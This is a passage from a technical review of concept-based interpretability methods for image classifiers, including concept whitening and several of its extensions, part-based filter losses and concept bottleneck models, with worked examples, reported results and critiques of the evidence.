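Suppose "apple" and "orange" are brothers under "fruit", and "snake weed" is their cousin under "weed". If an apple is 1.2 from an orange and 1.5 from a snake weed, and m₂ is 0.5, the second penalty is 1.2 − 1.5 + 0.5 = 0.2. Training reduces it by moving the apple closer to the orange or further from the snake weed.

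Rotation doesn't change distances, so this loss has to work by changing the filters, unlike the concept step in CW. This makes the method more powerful, but its axes are weaker evidence of what the layer would have learned from the main task alone.

The evidence for the method is mostly visual. In a two-dimensional map of the layer's vectors, CW scattered the three apple varieties among the other fruit, while the new method placed them together. Dai and colleagues also compared the two methods' top five images for each of six concepts. In layer 4, CW's images for Melrose apples were all weeds, while most of the new method's images fit their concepts. Dai and colleagues credit the semantic constraint loss with this improvement.

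The paper reports no purity scores, so it isn't clear how well the axes rank the remaining images. Accuracy in a 50-layer ResNet was about 69.2% with CW and 69.5% with the full method, but accuracy varied by more than three points over five runs. The paper also doesn't test the same network without whitening.

### Several concepts in one image

Medical images rarely have boxes for cropping like those in MS COCO, and a single lesion can show several concepts at once. Hou, Xu and Chen (2024) address this in *Concept-Attention Whitening for Interpretable Skin Lesion Diagnosis*, using only labels for whole images:

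1. Train a separate network to predict which concepts an image shows.
2. At each position, multiply that network's activation vector by the weights it uses for the concept. High values show where the evidence for the concept lies.
3. Rescale these values to between 0 and 1, and set them to 1 above a threshold of 0.5 and to 0 below it. The result is a mask.
4. When choosing the rotation, multiply the whitened feature maps by the mask before averaging them.

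Suppose a lesion has irregular streaks at two positions, with the whitened vectors (3, 0) and (1, 0), and a blue-whitish veil at two others, with (0, 2) and (0, 4). The average is (1, 1.5), so an axis for streaks fitted to this image would point more towards the veil than towards the streaks. With a correct mask for streaks, the average is (1, 0), and the axis points towards the streaks. Averaging over many images would also reduce the veil's influence, but not if veils and streaks usually occur together.

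This objective is linear in the axes because the masks are fixed and the score is a plain average. So for fixed features, the singular value decomposition described earlier would find the best rotation directly, although Hou and colleagues use gradient steps.

They tested the method on Derm7pt (827 images after filtering, with 12 concepts) and SkinCon (3,230 images, with 22 concepts). The table shows the AUC for the diagnosis, not for the concepts:

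| | Derm7pt | SkinCon |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet | 89.5% | 80.9% |
| CW | 86.5% | 79.5% |
| Concept-attention whitening | 88.6% | 80.5% |
| Best other concept-based method | 85.6% | 75.9% |

Average concept purity on Derm7pt rose from 74.8% without masks to 77.4% with them. Masks of the whole lesion reached 75.6%. Masks of random areas reached 75.9%, so over two fifths of the gain didn't depend on masking the right area. Hou and colleagues suggest that random masks help by acting as data augmentation.

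These differences are small for the amount of data. The Derm7pt test set has about 124 images (15% of 827), so the difference in diagnostic accuracy between the new method (84.8%) and CW (83.9%) is about one image. A reviewer therefore asked for cross-validation or bootstrapping. Hou and colleagues replied that they had averaged three runs and would add more statistics in future work.

Another reviewer objected that the masks come from a black-box classifier, which may highlight only the most distinctive part of a concept. Hou and colleagues answered that the datasets have no hand-drawn masks. A third criticism was that clinical concepts are often related, but the method forces their axes to be perpendicular. Hou and colleagues plan to relax this constraint, which would bring the method closer to Chen and colleagues' proposal.

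### Named and free axes in one group

The tree method still needs images for every named axis. Barton and colleagues tried to reduce this requirement with multi-granularity concept whitening (MGCW), which they presented at a 2026 workshop on explainable AI for computer vision. Cynthia Rudin co-wrote both this paper and the original CW paper, so it is not an independent evaluation of CW.

MGCW assigns a group of axes to each broad concept, such as "nape colour". Some axes in the group have a named sub-concept, such as "red nape", with its own images. Others are free axes, which have no images of their own. If x is an image's whitened vector and G is a group, MGCW maximizes

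Σₛ qₛ · mₛ + λ Σ_G [average over images x of G of max(qⱼ · x for j in G)], subject to QᵀQ = I

The first sum covers the named sub-concepts and works as in CW. The second covers images labelled only with the broad concept. Each of these images counts only towards the axis in its group where it already scores highest, a rule called winner-takes-all.

Suppose an image of a blue nape scores 0.2 on "black", 0.1 on "green", 0.4 on "red", 0.3 on "white" and 0.9 on the free axis. The image pulls only the free axis towards itself. If "red" had scored highest, the image would have pulled the "red" axis towards blue, and only the images labelled "red" would have countered this. The result can therefore depend on where the axes start.

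Barton and colleagues tested whether a free axis can learn a sub-concept without labels for it. They labelled black, green, red and white napes and included blue napes only as examples of "nape colour". With the module at the seventh of eight insertion points in an 18-layer ResNet, the top eight images on the free axis showed birds with blue napes.

This is encouraging, but the test was easy in one respect, because it had one missing colour and one free axis to represent it. Eight images also don't show how many other blue napes the axis missed. The researchers could have used the dataset's labels for blue napes to measure the axis's purity, but they don't report it. Training remained stable in further runs with several free axes per group, though Barton and colleagues describe these runs as exploratory.

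MGCW also leaves many axes without a name. The largest set of bird concepts has 36 sub-concepts in nine groups. The main experiments appear to use one free axis per group, which makes 45 axes in total, while the last layers of an 18-layer ResNet have 512 each.

The module's depth matters in much the same way as it does in CW. At the first two insertion points, the axes often responded to the background. Colour axes generally responded to matching images by the fifth or sixth insertion point, while axes for shapes, such as a forked tail, did so only by the seventh or eighth.

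Accuracy fell by less than 2% in most cases and always by less than 5%. The third and fourth insertion points preserved it best. On Places365, purity was highest at the eighth insertion point, but accuracy also fell more there than at most other points. Users may therefore have to choose between a purer axis and a more accurate classifier.

### How much purer the MGCW axes are

Barton and colleagues report that MGCW's purity matched or exceeded CW's at every insertion point. On the large set of bird concepts, MGCW's purity at the seventh insertion point was 0.822, compared with 0.670 for CW. On Places365, with MS COCO objects as concepts, the difference largely disappeared in the deeper layers. They attribute this to CW's existing ability to separate the groups of objects, such as food and sports equipment.

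They also compared MGCW with a concept bottleneck model. For MGCW, the table also includes baseline AUC, which compares a sub-concept with all others, and masked AUC, which compares it only with sub-concepts in its own group. All figures are for an 18-layer ResNet with the module at the same insertion point for each dataset.

| Concept set | MGCW, main result | Concept bottleneck | MGCW, baseline AUC | MGCW, masked AUC |
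|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, 9 sub-concepts | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.691 | 0.834 |
| Birds, 36 sub-concepts | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.616 | 0.865 |
| Objects, 20 sub-concepts | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.759 | 0.861 |
| Objects, 38 sub-concepts | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.758 | 0.887 |

On the large bird set, the concept bottleneck model scored 0.77 and ordinary CW scored 0.670. Barton and colleagues don't discuss it, but CW was the weakest of the three methods there. Beating CW on this set is therefore less impressive than beating the bottleneck model, and the margin over the bottleneck model was only about 0.05.

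The main result and the baseline AUC both seem to measure how well an axis ranks images of its sub-concept above images of all the other sub-concepts, yet they differ by 0.10 to 0.21, and the paper doesn't explain why. If the lower figures are the comparable ones, MGCW scored 0.616 on the large bird set, below both CW and the bottleneck model. Until this discrepancy is resolved, it is uncertain whether MGCW produces purer axes.

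The masked AUC is about 40% higher than the baseline AUC on the large bird set, but this may partly reflect an easier comparison, because it no longer tests whether a "green nape" axis ranks green napes above green backs. Barton and colleagues argue that masking isn't well defined for CW, because CW has no groups. But one could still rank green napes against other napes on a CW axis, which would show how much of the increase comes from the easier comparison.

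### Other ways to tie units to concepts

CW and its extensions rotate a layer's axes towards labelled images. In *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhang, Wu and Zhu (2017) instead train each filter in the last convolutional layers to respond to one part of one kind of object, such as a cat's head, without part labels.

They do this by comparing each feature map with a set of templates. An n×n map has n² positive templates, one for each position where the part might be. A template's value at distance D from that position, counted in horizontal and vertical steps, is

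τ · max(1 − 4D/n, −1)

where τ is a small positive constant. On an 8×8 map, the values are τ at the centre, 0.5τ one step away, 0 at two steps, −0.5τ at three and −τ from four steps on. There is also a negative template with −τ everywhere, for images of other kinds of objects.

The fit between a map and a template is the sum of the products of their values at each position. A map whose only nonzero value is 10 has a fit of 10τ with the template centred on that value. If the map has another 10 at least four steps away, the fit falls to 10τ − 10τ = 0. For an image of another kind of object, an empty map fits the negative template best.

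The method assigns each filter the category that activates it most. The training loss is the negative mutual information between feature maps and templates. It is low if each map clearly matches one template, which requires the filter to respond at a single place in images of its category and not at all in images of other categories.

Zhang and colleagues measured how often a filter's active area overlapped the same part of an animal with an IoU above 0.2. In networks trained to recognize one kind of animal, their modification raised the average from 0.348 to 0.654 in AlexNet and from 0.495 to 0.770 in VGG-16. These scores are limited by the broad part labels, which counted an eye as part of the head. The modified networks also multiply each map by its best template and remove negative values, which by itself eliminates scattered activity.

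The modified VGG-16 was less accurate than the original at recognizing a single kind of animal (95.4% versus 98.7%) but more accurate at distinguishing six (91.6% versus 89.7%). It had an extra convolutional layer, which may have contributed to the gain. The method doesn't guarantee that a filter matches a part people have a word for, so someone still has to name the filters. It also can't share a filter between categories, such as one for the legs of both cats and dogs.

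Concept bottleneck models need far more labels but restrict the classifier more. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), one network predicts 112 attributes of a bird, such as wing colour and beak shape, and then predicts the species from them. Another predicts clinical features of a knee x-ray and then the severity of arthritis. A user can correct a wrongly predicted concept and see how the final prediction changes.

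*GlassMol* (2026), which applies this design to molecules, points out that every prediction has to pass through the concept layer. CW does not guarantee this, because of the bypass described earlier. Even when predictions do pass through this layer, the concept values can still leak other information.

Label quality also limits what a bottleneck can learn. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) notes that in the bird data, all training images of a species have the same concept labels. An image in which the tail is hidden may therefore still be labelled "forked tail", and a model can predict that label only by recognizing the species or something associated with it. The results also depend heavily on the weight of the concept loss, which was 0.01 for the birds and 1 for the x-rays.

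### Choosing a method

CW also works in graph networks, which process atoms and the connections between them. *Explainable AI in drug discovery* (Proietti, Ragno and colleagues, 2023) aligned axes with molecular properties and reported better classification on several benchmarks. *Interpretable Graph Neural Networks for Classifying Structure and Magnetism in Delafossite Compounds* (Joseph, Kiem and colleagues, 2025) classified crystal structures with 84.9% accuracy using CW and 85.6% using batch normalization.

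For images, the choice depends mainly on how the concepts are related and which labels are available:

| Concept set | Method to try | Labels needed | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few unrelated concepts | CW | Separate example images, ideally cropped | Purity of each axis |
| A complete tree of concepts | Hierarchical tree whitening | Images for every concept, and the tree | Purity, which Dai and colleagues did not report |
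| Several concepts per image, with unknown locations | Concept-attention whitening | Concept labels for whole images | Whether the masks work better than random ones |
| Known groups with some unnamed sub-concepts | MGCW | Images for each group and for some sub-concepts | Purity of a free axis for a sub-concept left out on purpose |
| Object parts without labels | Part loss of Zhang and colleagues | Object classes only | Which part each filter represents, on new images |
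| Concepts that people must be able to correct | Concept bottleneck model | Concept labels for the main training images | Leakage, and predictions after corrections |
| Concepts that normally occur together | Concept bottleneck model, or separately fitted directions | Examples of each concept with and without the other | Each concept in the absence of the other |

The last row lists no form of CW because all the tested versions force the axes to be uncorrelated. A project that needs CW for other reasons can combine "airplane" and "sky" into one concept, or leave one of them out, because whitening can't produce two correlated axes.
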